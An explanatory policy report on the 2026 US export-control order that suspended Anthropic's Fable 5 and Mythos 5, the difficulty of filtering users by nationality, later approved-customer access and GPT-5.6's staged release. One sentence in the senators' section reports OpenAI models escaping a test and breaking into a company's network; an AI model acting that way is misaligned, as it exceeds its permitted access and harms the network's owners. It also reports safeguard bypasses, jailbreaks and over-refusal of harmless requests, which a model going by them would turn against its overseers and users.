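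Combining signals such as phone number, bank card and IP address doesn't help much, because they all reflect where a person lives. A French engineer on a work visa in San Francisco probably has an American phone number, an American bank card and a Californian IP address. An American who has retired to Paris probably has the French equivalents. A provider that relied on these signals would confidently misclassify both people.

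Anthropic could still have filtered users by location, but only roughly. Blocking every connection from abroad would have removed most foreign users within hours. It would have missed the millions of foreigners living in the United States, whom the order also covered, and anyone abroad with a VPN could have got back in.

### Businesses and software agents

Anthropic knows even less about the people who use Claude at work, because its contract is with the employer, which decides who gets an account. For example, Anthropic has announced a partnership in which Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees across 56 countries. TCS is one of the easier cases because it is an Indian company, so the order treated the company itself as foreign. An American company with the same workforce could have kept using Fable 5, but only through employees who were not foreign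 nationals, and only the company would know who they were.

Many businesses also connect their own software to Claude through an API, so the person who benefits may never log in. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that compliance could extend to internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts or code to a restricted model. It also advised companies to look for integrations that switch to the newest model automatically, since some might be calling Fable 5 without anyone choosing it.

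Suppose an American bank runs an agent that uses Claude to review new code every night. The agent has no nationality, and it sends its requests automatically from a server in Virginia, using the bank's access key. In the morning, a developer in New York and another in Toronto read the results. If receiving the model's answers counts as an export, the bank has exported them to the developer in Toronto, but Anthropic sees only the server in Virginia. To comply, the bank would have to track where the answers go after they leave the agent, including when one agent passes them to another.

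Anthropic knew much more about its own staff than about its users. Its privacy notice for job applicants covers nationality, citizenship, passports and visas, which it needs to check whether someone may work. US employers must also record each new worker's immigration category on a federal form, Form I-9. That category doesn't always show whether a worker counts as foreign under the export rules, because the form groups refugees and people with asylum with workers on temporary visas. Of these, the export rules treat only the visa holders as foreign.

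### The legal test and the documents that meet it

The test is legal status, according to the statute's text at CustomsMobile. Citizens, lawful permanent residents and "protected individuals" such as refugees pass it wherever they live, and everyone else counts as foreign.

Other federal rules define a US person differently. Like the cloud identity rule proposed in 2024, a Justice Department regulation on transfers of sensitive data, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*, counts anyone in the United States as a US person, even a citizen of a "country of concern".

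The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* generally consider only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became Canadian counts as Canadian. This made no difference under the June order, which barred all foreigners, but a provider would need to know users' most recent citizenship or permanent residence to apply an order aimed only at China. The separate rules on military exports are stricter because they treat a release as an export to every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

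Few of the documents that people carry settle the question:

| Document | Does it show that the holder is not a foreign national? | Difficulty for an online check |
|---|---|---|
| US passport or passport card | Yes | Only about half of Americans have one |
| US birth certificate | Usually | It has no photo, so it does not show who is presenting it |
| Certificate of naturalisation | Yes | Only naturalised citizens have one |
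| Green card | Yes | Only permanent residents have one |
| Enhanced driving licence | Yes | Only five states issue them: Michigan, Minnesota, New York, Vermont and Washington |
| Ordinary driving licence, including most that meet the federal REAL ID standard | No | States also issue them to foreigners on temporary visas |
| Social Security card | No | Foreigners with permission to work can get a number |
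| Foreign passport | No | The holder may also be a US citizen or have a green card |

The last row causes a problem because a provider cannot assume that everyone who shows a foreign passport is a foreign national. The United States has roughly 13 million permanent residents, and most travel on another country's passport. Before refusing someone with a foreign passport, a provider would also have to ask about their status in the United States.

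Many US citizens would also struggle to prove their citizenship. In a 2023 survey that the Brennan Center for Justice helped to run, about 9% of voting-age citizens, or 21 million people, could not readily produce a passport, birth certificate or other proof of citizenship. The share who could not pass an online check would be higher, because the survey counted birth certificates as proof and online checks usually require a document with a photo. People who pay for AI models are probably more likely than the average American to have a passport, so the share among them would be somewhat lower.

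### A million wrong decisions

Suppose that Anthropic had to sort 200 million users and could do so with an error rate of 0.5%. The number of users is an assumption. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", while The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* put its monthly users in the tens of millions. Suppose also that a quarter of the users are eligible Americans, and that the check is equally accurate for everyone:

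| | Eligible Americans | Foreign nationals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50 million | 150 million | 200 million |
| Correct decisions | 49.75 million admitted | 149.25 million refused | 199 million |
| Wrong decisions | 250,000 shut out | 750,000 admitted | 1 million |

"Americans" here includes permanent residents and protected individuals. A check that is right 99.5% of the time would still let in 750,000 foreigners, each of whom could count as a violation of the order. With 40 million users in the same proportions, it would let in 150,000, still far too many for a company facing criminal penalties.

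Anthropic could reduce that number by refusing everyone whose documents were doubtful, but this would exclude more Americans. If 9% of the 50 million eligible users had no proof at hand, 4.5 million would lose access for lack of documents, 18 times as many as the check wrongly refuses. If Anthropic accepted only US passports, and half of these users lacked one, 25 million would lose access.

The assumption of equal accuracy is also optimistic. Honest users make random mistakes, such as submitting a blurry photo, but a determined foreign user can try again with a better forgery or pay an American to take the test. The error rate would therefore be highest among the people the government most wanted to exclude.

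Time was also an obstacle. To check 200 million people in 90 minutes, Anthropic would have had to process about 37,000 every second. If 1 case in 100 had needed human review, reviewers would have had 2 million cases to check.

### Anthropic's identity checks

Anthropic already had a way to check some users' identities, which TechRadar reported on in April 2026, two months before the order. The checks run through Persona, the company OpenAI uses for trusted access. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The process usually takes less than five minutes.

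The July 2026 version of the consumer privacy policy, which ConductAtlas has compared with the previous one line by line, describes the data in more detail. Depending on the method, Anthropic may collect:

- an image of the document and the information on it, such as the ID number and date of birth
- a photo or video of the user
- a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements of the face that software can compare with the photo on the document
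- the result of the check.

Persona holds the document images and selfies. Anthropic can view them there, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep its own copies. Age checks are partly separate. Anthropic uses another company, Yoti, to reinstate accounts it disabled because the user seemed to be under 18.

Anthropic could not have used these checks to comply with the order. They establish who someone is, and Anthropic accepts driving licences from American states and identity cards from most countries. A French engineer in San Francisco and an American colleague could both pass with Californian licences, and their results would look the same. To comply, Anthropic would have had to reject most of the documents it accepted and add a question about permanent residence and asylum.

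It also asks only some people. A user may see the request when trying to use certain capabilities, during what Anthropic calls routine platform integrity checks, or as part of other safety and compliance measures. Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic said in a statement, reported by the Miami Herald and others, that the new policy applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. Anthropic may well have been using the checks that way in June, but its own wording allows much wider use.

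Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the changes to the Free, Pro and Max plans, which leaves out business customers on Team and Enterprise accounts and the developer platform. However, a later version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* adds verification for organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number, along with an identity document for one person. This would tell Anthropic that a company exists and where it is registered, but would identify only one of the people using the account.

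### Whether the new privacy policy was a response to the order

The policy became widely known a few days after the shutdown, and many people connected the two. HSF Kramer wrote that between the order and its withdrawal, Anthropic had updated its policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, "presumably in an effort to comply with the directive". Techzine also discussed the policy alongside the blocked models. Shihipar said the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout".

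The dates support Shihipar. Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, the day before Fable 5's release and four days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived, with an effective date of 8 July. ConductAtlas (2026) captured the new text at 00:06 UTC on 9 June, the evening of 8 June in Washington, although The Next Web gives the publication date as 17 June.

The identity checks are older still. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* compares Anthropic's help page on those two dates. Apart from the date line, the only change is in the instructions for appealing a ban. If Anthropic had adapted its checks to the order, users would have had to bring different documents, and this page would have needed to tell them so.

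HSF Kramer also seems to be mistaken about the content, because none of the changed lines in the consumer policy mentions citizenship or nationality. The policy covers the information on the document a user submits, and a passport scan shows the holder's nationality, so Anthropic could learn the nationality of some users. But Anthropic didn't announce that it would collect this information, and a user who submits a driving licence does not provide it.

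Nothing in the policy's text suggests that Anthropic drafted it with export controls in mind. The policy leaves out nationality and all business customers, and a company preparing to separate foreigners from Americans would be unlikely to omit either. Anthropic may still have been considering export controls, because the White House had reportedly threatened it with them earlier over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos.

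### The costs of checking everyone

Facial data creates the clearest legal risk. Under the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company that scans faces without valid consent can owe between $1,000 and $5,000 each time. According to The Next Web, Facebook paid $650 million in 2021 to settle a class action under this law. A provider that scanned a million people in Illinois without valid consent, once each, could owe between $1 billion and $5 billion. A company that had to build the system overnight might well make a mistake, even though asking for consent in the right form is not difficult.

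EU law treats biometric data used to identify someone as a special category, which companies can process only on narrow grounds. The main one here is explicit consent. The lawyer Tanya Chib, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that consent is valid under EU law only if refusing has no adverse consequences, and that Anthropic's policy does not explain what happens to users who decline. Her objection would be much stronger if everyone who declined lost access to the model. Anthropic also could not have relied on the June order, because a "legal obligation" is grounds for processing under EU data protection law only if it comes from EU or member state law. Anthropic could have avoided much of this problem by refusing everyone in Europe, but that would have excluded the Americans who live there.

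A leak of facial data would do lasting damage because people can't change their face as they would a stolen password. Persona has already had a security incident in which, according to The Next Web, about 2,500 of its files were accessible on a US government-authorised server, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. Discord, a messaging service, chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 and dropped it after users objected. They objected partly to one of Persona's investors, the venture capital firm led by Peter Thiel, which has also invested in Anthropic.

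Discrimination laws also create a risk, because a provider that learns its customers' citizenship must then refuse some of them on that basis. Federal law is more specific about workers than about customers. The Immigration and Nationality Act bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring and firing, unless another law, a regulation, an executive order or a government contract requires it. The export statute takes its definition of "protected individual" from this act, so the act protects almost exactly the people whom the export rules do not count as foreign. An employer who kept Fable 5 from a French engineer on a temporary visa would therefore be unlikely to violate this part of the act, but one who demanded extra documents from green-card holders might. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that it had combined its export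 control checks with its checks on new workers' right to work, and had asked permanent residents for unnecessary documents.

The main federal law on discrimination against customers is Section 1981, a civil rights statute passed after the Civil War that gives everyone the same right to make contracts. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether it stops private companies from discriminating against foreigners. The federal law on hotels, restaurants and similar public places bans discrimination by national origin but does not mention citizenship.

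California's Unruh Civil Rights Act goes further. It explicitly bars businesses of every kind from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status, and a successful claimant can recover at least $4,000 for each offence. The act makes an exception where federal law requires a business to check immigration status or act on the result.

That exception would probably have covered Anthropic while the June order was in force, although a customer could have argued that an order beyond the government's powers did not "require" anything. It would not have covered a company that kept refusing foreigners after Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June, or one that began refusing them before any order, as a precaution. Asking about nationality without refusing anyone is much safer under the discrimination laws, but it means storing sensitive data about millions of people in case the government one day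 wants it, and providers had little reason to do that before June 2026.

### Alternatives to checking every user

The quickest alternative is self-declaration, in which users tick a box to confirm that they are not foreign nationals. Anthropic could probably have added this within hours. The export regulations already accept a similar confirmation for certain encryption software. Under section 734.17, a company offering such software for download can meet its duties by blocking foreign governments' internet addresses, warning users that export controls apply, and requiring them to confirm that the software is not for a government user.

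A declaration has some legal value, because someone who lies on it cannot then claim ignorance of the rule. But it would have done little to reassure officials worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence, whose staff would lie. It also works better for software that the government considers safe for most people to use than for a model it wants to keep from every foreigner.

Businesses could instead certify their own staff. Amazon does roughly this with AWS GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for sensitive government work. Amazon checks that the customer is an American organisation and that the person responsible for the account is a US citizen or permanent resident. The customer then decides which employees get access and is responsible for making sure they are eligible. American employers already hold immigration information about their workers, which they can use for this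 check.

Certification would have suited a bank or a defence contractor much better than a software firm that sells a product built on Claude. A software firm knows its own employees but not its customers' employees, so it would need certificates from those customers, some of whom might have customers of their own. Anthropic would also have kept some of the risk, because the government can impose civil penalties for an illegal export even if the exporter did not know about it. Certification also takes time, and Anthropic would have been asking existing customers to reorganise their staff's access over a weekend, whereas GovCloud customers choose a restricted service before they start.

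Ownership tests require no personal data. Anthropic can enforce its existing bar on companies under Chinese control using only company records. That bar could not have satisfied an order that excluded a Canadian programmer at an American company, but it addresses the danger named in Lutnick's letter more directly than a test of every user's nationality. The government later moved towards approving organisations. A second letter on 26 June, quoted by Tech Policy Press, let listed entities and "their foreign national employees" use Mythos 5, so nobody had to check the nationality of their staff.

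Digital credentials might eventually make individual checks less intrusive. Modern passports contain a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the government that issued them. A phone can read the chip and produce a cryptographic proof, known as a zero-knowledge proof, that the request comes from someone with a genuine US passport. The provider would learn that the user is a US national without learning their name, passport number or date of birth.

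A digital proof of citizenship based on a passport would solve much of the privacy problem. It would also prevent some errors, because a digital signature is far harder to forge than a photo of a document. But it would not help citizens without a passport, and permanent residents and refugees would need a separate credential that works in the same way. Mobile driving licences are more common than digital passports in some states, but they generally do not prove citizenship. A passport-based proof also shows only that someone has access to the passport. To confirm that this person owns it, the provider would need a face scan or a trusted device, and either would bring back some of the privacy problem. In June 2026 Anthropic did not accept any digital identity documents.

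The best Anthropic could have done within a few weeks was probably to accept certificates from American businesses, check the passports or green cards of individuals willing to show them, and block everyone else. Most individual subscribers would have stayed locked out at first, and Anthropic would have taken on most of the costs above for an order that lasted 18 days.

### What a perfect filter would have stopped

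Even if Anthropic had been able to identify every foreign national instantly and without error, the bypass that led to the order would still have worked. Amazon is an American company and a trusted partner, and an American customer who discovered the same technique could have kept using it. A nationality filter would have stopped the researchers only if they were foreign nationals, and then it would have prevented a useful warning.

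Separating users by nationality would also have left Americans free to pass on the model's answers. R Street notes that nothing in the order stopped an American from asking Fable 5 a question and forwarding the answer to a foreigner. Other export rules might apply if the answer contained controlled technical information, but Anthropic would have no way of seeing the forwarded message.

The filter's effectiveness against people who already use false accounts depends on what it checks. If it checked only the account holder's nationality, the proxy networks behind the distillation campaigns could have recruited or paid Americans to open accounts for them. Moonshot sent its customers' requests to Claude through other people's accounts, so the person typing was not the account holder. Stolen access keys would have worked just as well, because a key taken from an American company carries that company's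 approval.

Like other vetting, the filter would still have hindered abuse, since finding thousands of willing Americans with passports is much harder than creating thousands of email addresses. But an identity check alone would provide most of this benefit, because the main difficulty for a proxy network is supplying a new real person for each account, whatever passport that person holds.

Foreign intelligence services, the threat Lutnick cited, are among the groups best able to obtain an American identity or work through an American company. The filter would have worked most reliably against people with no reason to hide their nationality, such as the Canadian developers at Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued over the order.

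## Government approval of customers and later access rules, 26 June to December 2026

The government first avoided the nationality problem by approving named organisations. On 26 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved customers to use Mythos 5, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. In the same weeks, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers whose names officials had seen. A BIS rule in November was based instead on where a customer's company has its headquarters, but it covers access to advanced chips, not the use of a model.

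### The letter of 26 June

Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, whom he had met during the talks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei reduced friction by keeping out of the way.

Under the letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A", to their foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees (quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Annex A listed more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, so many partners, including those abroad,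 were still waiting for access to be restored.

Naming customers removes the need to check individuals, because the exemption covers everyone a listed organisation employs. Suppose a listed American bank has an American developer in New York and a Canadian one in Toronto. Under the first order, Anthropic could serve only the developer in New York, but it had no way to tell the two apart. Under the second letter, it could serve both, so it only had to know that the account belonged to the bank, and the bank decided which of its staff to trust with access.

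The exemption mentions employees, so it may not cover contractors. A French consultant who works at the bank but is employed by another firm might still have needed a licence. Contractors are also a security risk, since the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview in April used the credentials of someone at a contractor.

Officials can review 100 organisations this way, but they could not have reviewed the hundreds of millions of people to whom Anthropic had offered Fable 5. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, which Wingrove and Metz took as a sign that the government was still wary of making the underlying technology widely available, even with Anthropic's added limits.

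Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A power company that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its systems could therefore lose access to the model without having done anything wrong.

### The end of the controls and Anthropic's commitments

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls in the 12 June letter. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, including for deemed exports to foreigners inside the United States, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

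In his letter that day, Lutnick listed three things Anthropic had agreed to do, as Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports. It would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of four commitments:

- Early access: before releasing a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will let government partners test both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's own technical staff will work alongside them.
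- Information sharing: Anthropic will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also join the vulnerability clearinghouse set up under Executive Order 14409.
- Joint research: Anthropic will create teams to work on shared government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
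- A common standard: Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic presented these commitments as its own proposals, partly based on almost two years of earlier work with government testers. They are less voluntary than they look, because Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. No state or EU law requires Anthropic to report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody, but if it did not report a serious one, Commerce could cite the broken commitment as a reason to restrict its models again.

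It is unclear how serious a breach would have to be. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain secret. It also found no criteria in the letter for reimposing the controls, and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The letter also did not protect downstream customers, who had no say in the controls or their removal. Spencer Fane notes that 18 days without a model falls into a gap in many contracts. Sellers typically give a credit for shorter outages, and longer ones might let the customer end the contract. It advises customers to agree in advance who pays if a government order makes a model unavailable, and to insist on prompt notice of any threatened order.

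Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. On 30 June, however, it was still coordinating with the government about extending Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad, although it no longer needed a licence for any of them. Officials therefore seem to have kept some influence over who got the model after giving up the legal power they had used to restrict it.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

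OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's shutdown. In late June, the national cyber director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

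A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure that its safeguards were adequate. Nobody had reported a bypass of the model.

Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and, according to The Information, warned OpenAI not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told staff the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

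OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June, the day Lutnick lifted restrictions on Mythos 5. Its own announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is vaguer about the government's role. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. The Stack reported that Bloomberg had counted 20 partners with access through Amazon Bedrock.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers before OpenAI could serve them. They also report that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback, which is different from asking permission. It is not publicly known whether officials rejected anyone. The order to Anthropic had come two weeks earlier, so OpenAI would have been reluctant to serve a customer officials objected to, and their feedback may have worked much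 like a veto.

OpenAI had spent over 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It also reported that the flagship version, Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack by itself. That put the model below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety framework.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, then ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that OpenAI had the "green light", and the company released the model to the public on 9 July, as described in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*.

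### Anthropic's and OpenAI's cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An order under export control law, backed by criminal and civil penalties | A request with no stated legal force |
| Trigger | Amazon's report of a bypass | The model's abilities |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Access during the restrictions | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners from the first day |
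| Wait for general access | 19 days from the shutdown to the return of Fable 5 | 13 days from the preview to public release |

Restricting a model before release is much less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, which explains much of the difference between the two cases. Anthropic's customers had already started using Fable 5 when they lost it overnight, while OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had not yet used. OpenAI still argued that the process kept the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad, and should not become the "long-term default".

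Anthropic's planned share listing gave it another reason to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, writes that open hostility with the administration could obstruct the listing, as could the risk of officials switching the company's models off again.

A request is less forceful than an order, but it is harder to challenge in court. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, could ask a judge to cancel Lutnick's letter. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 but was not among the chosen partners had no order to challenge, and OpenAI could truthfully say its decision was voluntary.

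OpenAI said it was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for future releases. The law firm Mayer Brown thought this work could lead to more carefully targeted controls.

### The charge of licensing without rules

On his first day back in office, President Trump had revoked a Biden-era requirement for developers to submit safety tests. Critics said his administration was now building a stricter system without writing it down. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime" built from laws meant for other purposes. Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, called it an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules", as Roytburg and Nolan report. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described a shift towards "ad hoc government control".

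An informal system could be unfair even if every official acts in good faith. Without published criteria, a rejected company cannot show that it met them, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats a company it has quarrelled with more harshly than that company's rivals. This was a practical concern because Anthropic was suing over the Pentagon's supply-chain decision at the time.

When Axios reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that each company decides for itself when and how widely to release a model. The official cited Executive Order 14409, under which testing is voluntary. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, defended the handling of Anthropic's case by pointing out that the department had begun restoring access within two weeks.

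The official was right that no law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. But a week earlier, in a 30 June post quoted by Fox Business, Lutnick had written that Commerce worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that BIS had tools to limit the spread of models if developers did not follow the executive order. A developer that hears both statements has good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

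Five Democratic senators took up the problem in a U.S. Senate letter (2026) to the administration on 3 August. They accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers, but asked for an explanation of the process within 30 days. Among other things, they wanted to know:

- how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk
- whether they will use export controls again to restrict foreigners inside the United States
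- how a company can present technical evidence, and how it can appeal
- what legal authority officials rely on when they ask a developer to change a model under threat of export controls.

The senators argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI company roughly doubled after Anthropic's shutdown, though share prices can rise for many reasons. They also cited a company whose network OpenAI's models had broken into after escaping a test in July. The company used a Chinese model to investigate the intrusion because American models refused to help. This is better evidence about overly strict safeguards than about government orders, but a developer that fears another order will probably accept more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's fix for the Amazon bypass made Fable 5 refuse more of them.

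### The November rule on advanced chips

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American AI chips in other countries. It took effect three days later, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

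BIS already required a licence to ship advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, but the company could rent the same chips from a data centre in, say, Japan. The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places.

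The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them.

A supplier needs the licence if it knows about the intended use. That condition alone would give suppliers a reason not to ask customers questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

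The duty continues after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Japan has only Japanese customers when it buys its chips, and later starts providing large amounts of computing power to a Shanghai company, it then needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions. BIS will consider each application individually.

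The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts. BIS does not regard them as the same kind of security threat.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed.

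The new rule resembles, in some respects, the know-your-customer scheme that Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024 and never completed. But it requires ownership information only where large amounts of computing power are involved, which is closer to what Egan and Heim recommended in 2023.

### Headquarters instead of nationality

The November rule controls chips according to who will benefit from them, and does not settle whether using a model over the internet is an export. Someone who sends prompts to Claude uses a model that Anthropic or a cloud company runs, and does not control the chips it runs on. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it.

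The June order and the November rule also sort customers very differently:

| Customer | June order, for using Fable 5 | November rule, for renting many advanced chips in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A French company in Paris | Barred | No licence needed |
| A Chinese citizen working for that French company | Barred | No licence needed |
| A Canadian developer at an American company | Barred | No licence needed |
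| An American subsidiary of a Shanghai company, with only American staff | Allowed by the order, but not by Anthropic's ownership rule | Licence needed |

The headquarters test is much easier to apply. A data centre operator can look up a company's owners without checking its employees' passports, and it has far fewer customers of this size than Anthropic has users. The test also fits the stated danger better, because it does not class a Canadian programmer as a Chinese military intelligence risk.

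Customers might get around the rule by hiding who owns them. A front company in a third country might pass if its owner on paper is respectable, and so might a reseller that conceals its customers. The rule also covers indirect access, so the data centre has to check who is buying through resellers, but it may do little better than Anthropic did with proxy networks.

The rule could hinder distillation even after a company has collected Claude's answers, when Anthropic's account bans can no longer help. A Chinese company with millions of those answers still needs computing power to train a model on them, and it may now find it harder to rent that power abroad.

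In October, China proposed export controls that distinguish more explicitly between models and their use. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If the United States had made the same distinction in June, Anthropic could have kept serving foreign customers from its American servers.

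### Proposals for a power to block models

In June, Anthropic objected to the government's method but accepted that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments" under a statute. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

In November, Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Blocking training could stop a developer from creating a model at all, whereas in June Anthropic had talked about blocking a model's deployment. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

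David Sacks, who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it should control, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable, because a company worth almost a trillion dollars can afford audits that would burden a smaller rival, and Anthropic has offered to supply some of the tests. But the informal system also favours large companies with access to senior officials. A statute could at least exempt small developers openly, and a court could check whether the regulator had followed it.

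Some members of Congress want a statute too. The five senators urged the administration to work with them on a public and lasting framework. The September Senate draft would override state AI laws and, according to the title of Stan's report on it, let the government block unsafe models.

Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on frontier releases but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security", S&P Global reported. At the same hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, praised Anthropic's cooperation and questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward.

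### Access to the newest models

By December 2026 the leading providers were again selling their strongest general models to the public, but they reserved the least restricted versions for customers they had vetted. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 together in November. Its 30-day retention rule generally applies to both, and security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities that ordinary Fable customers do not get.

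OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards to everyone except approved Daybreak Red organisations, for which the model refuses fewer requests. Under both companies' schemes, a customer can get fewer restrictions only if the provider has approved its organisation and its purpose.

No second order like the one to Anthropic had become public by early December. The best test of whether Commerce would issue another was the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in July, after which Commerce is not known to have restricted the model. But "is informed" letters are private, and the public learned about the one in June mainly because two models became unavailable. If Commerce has since used the threat of another letter to get a developer to delay a model or drop a customer, outsiders might never hear about it.
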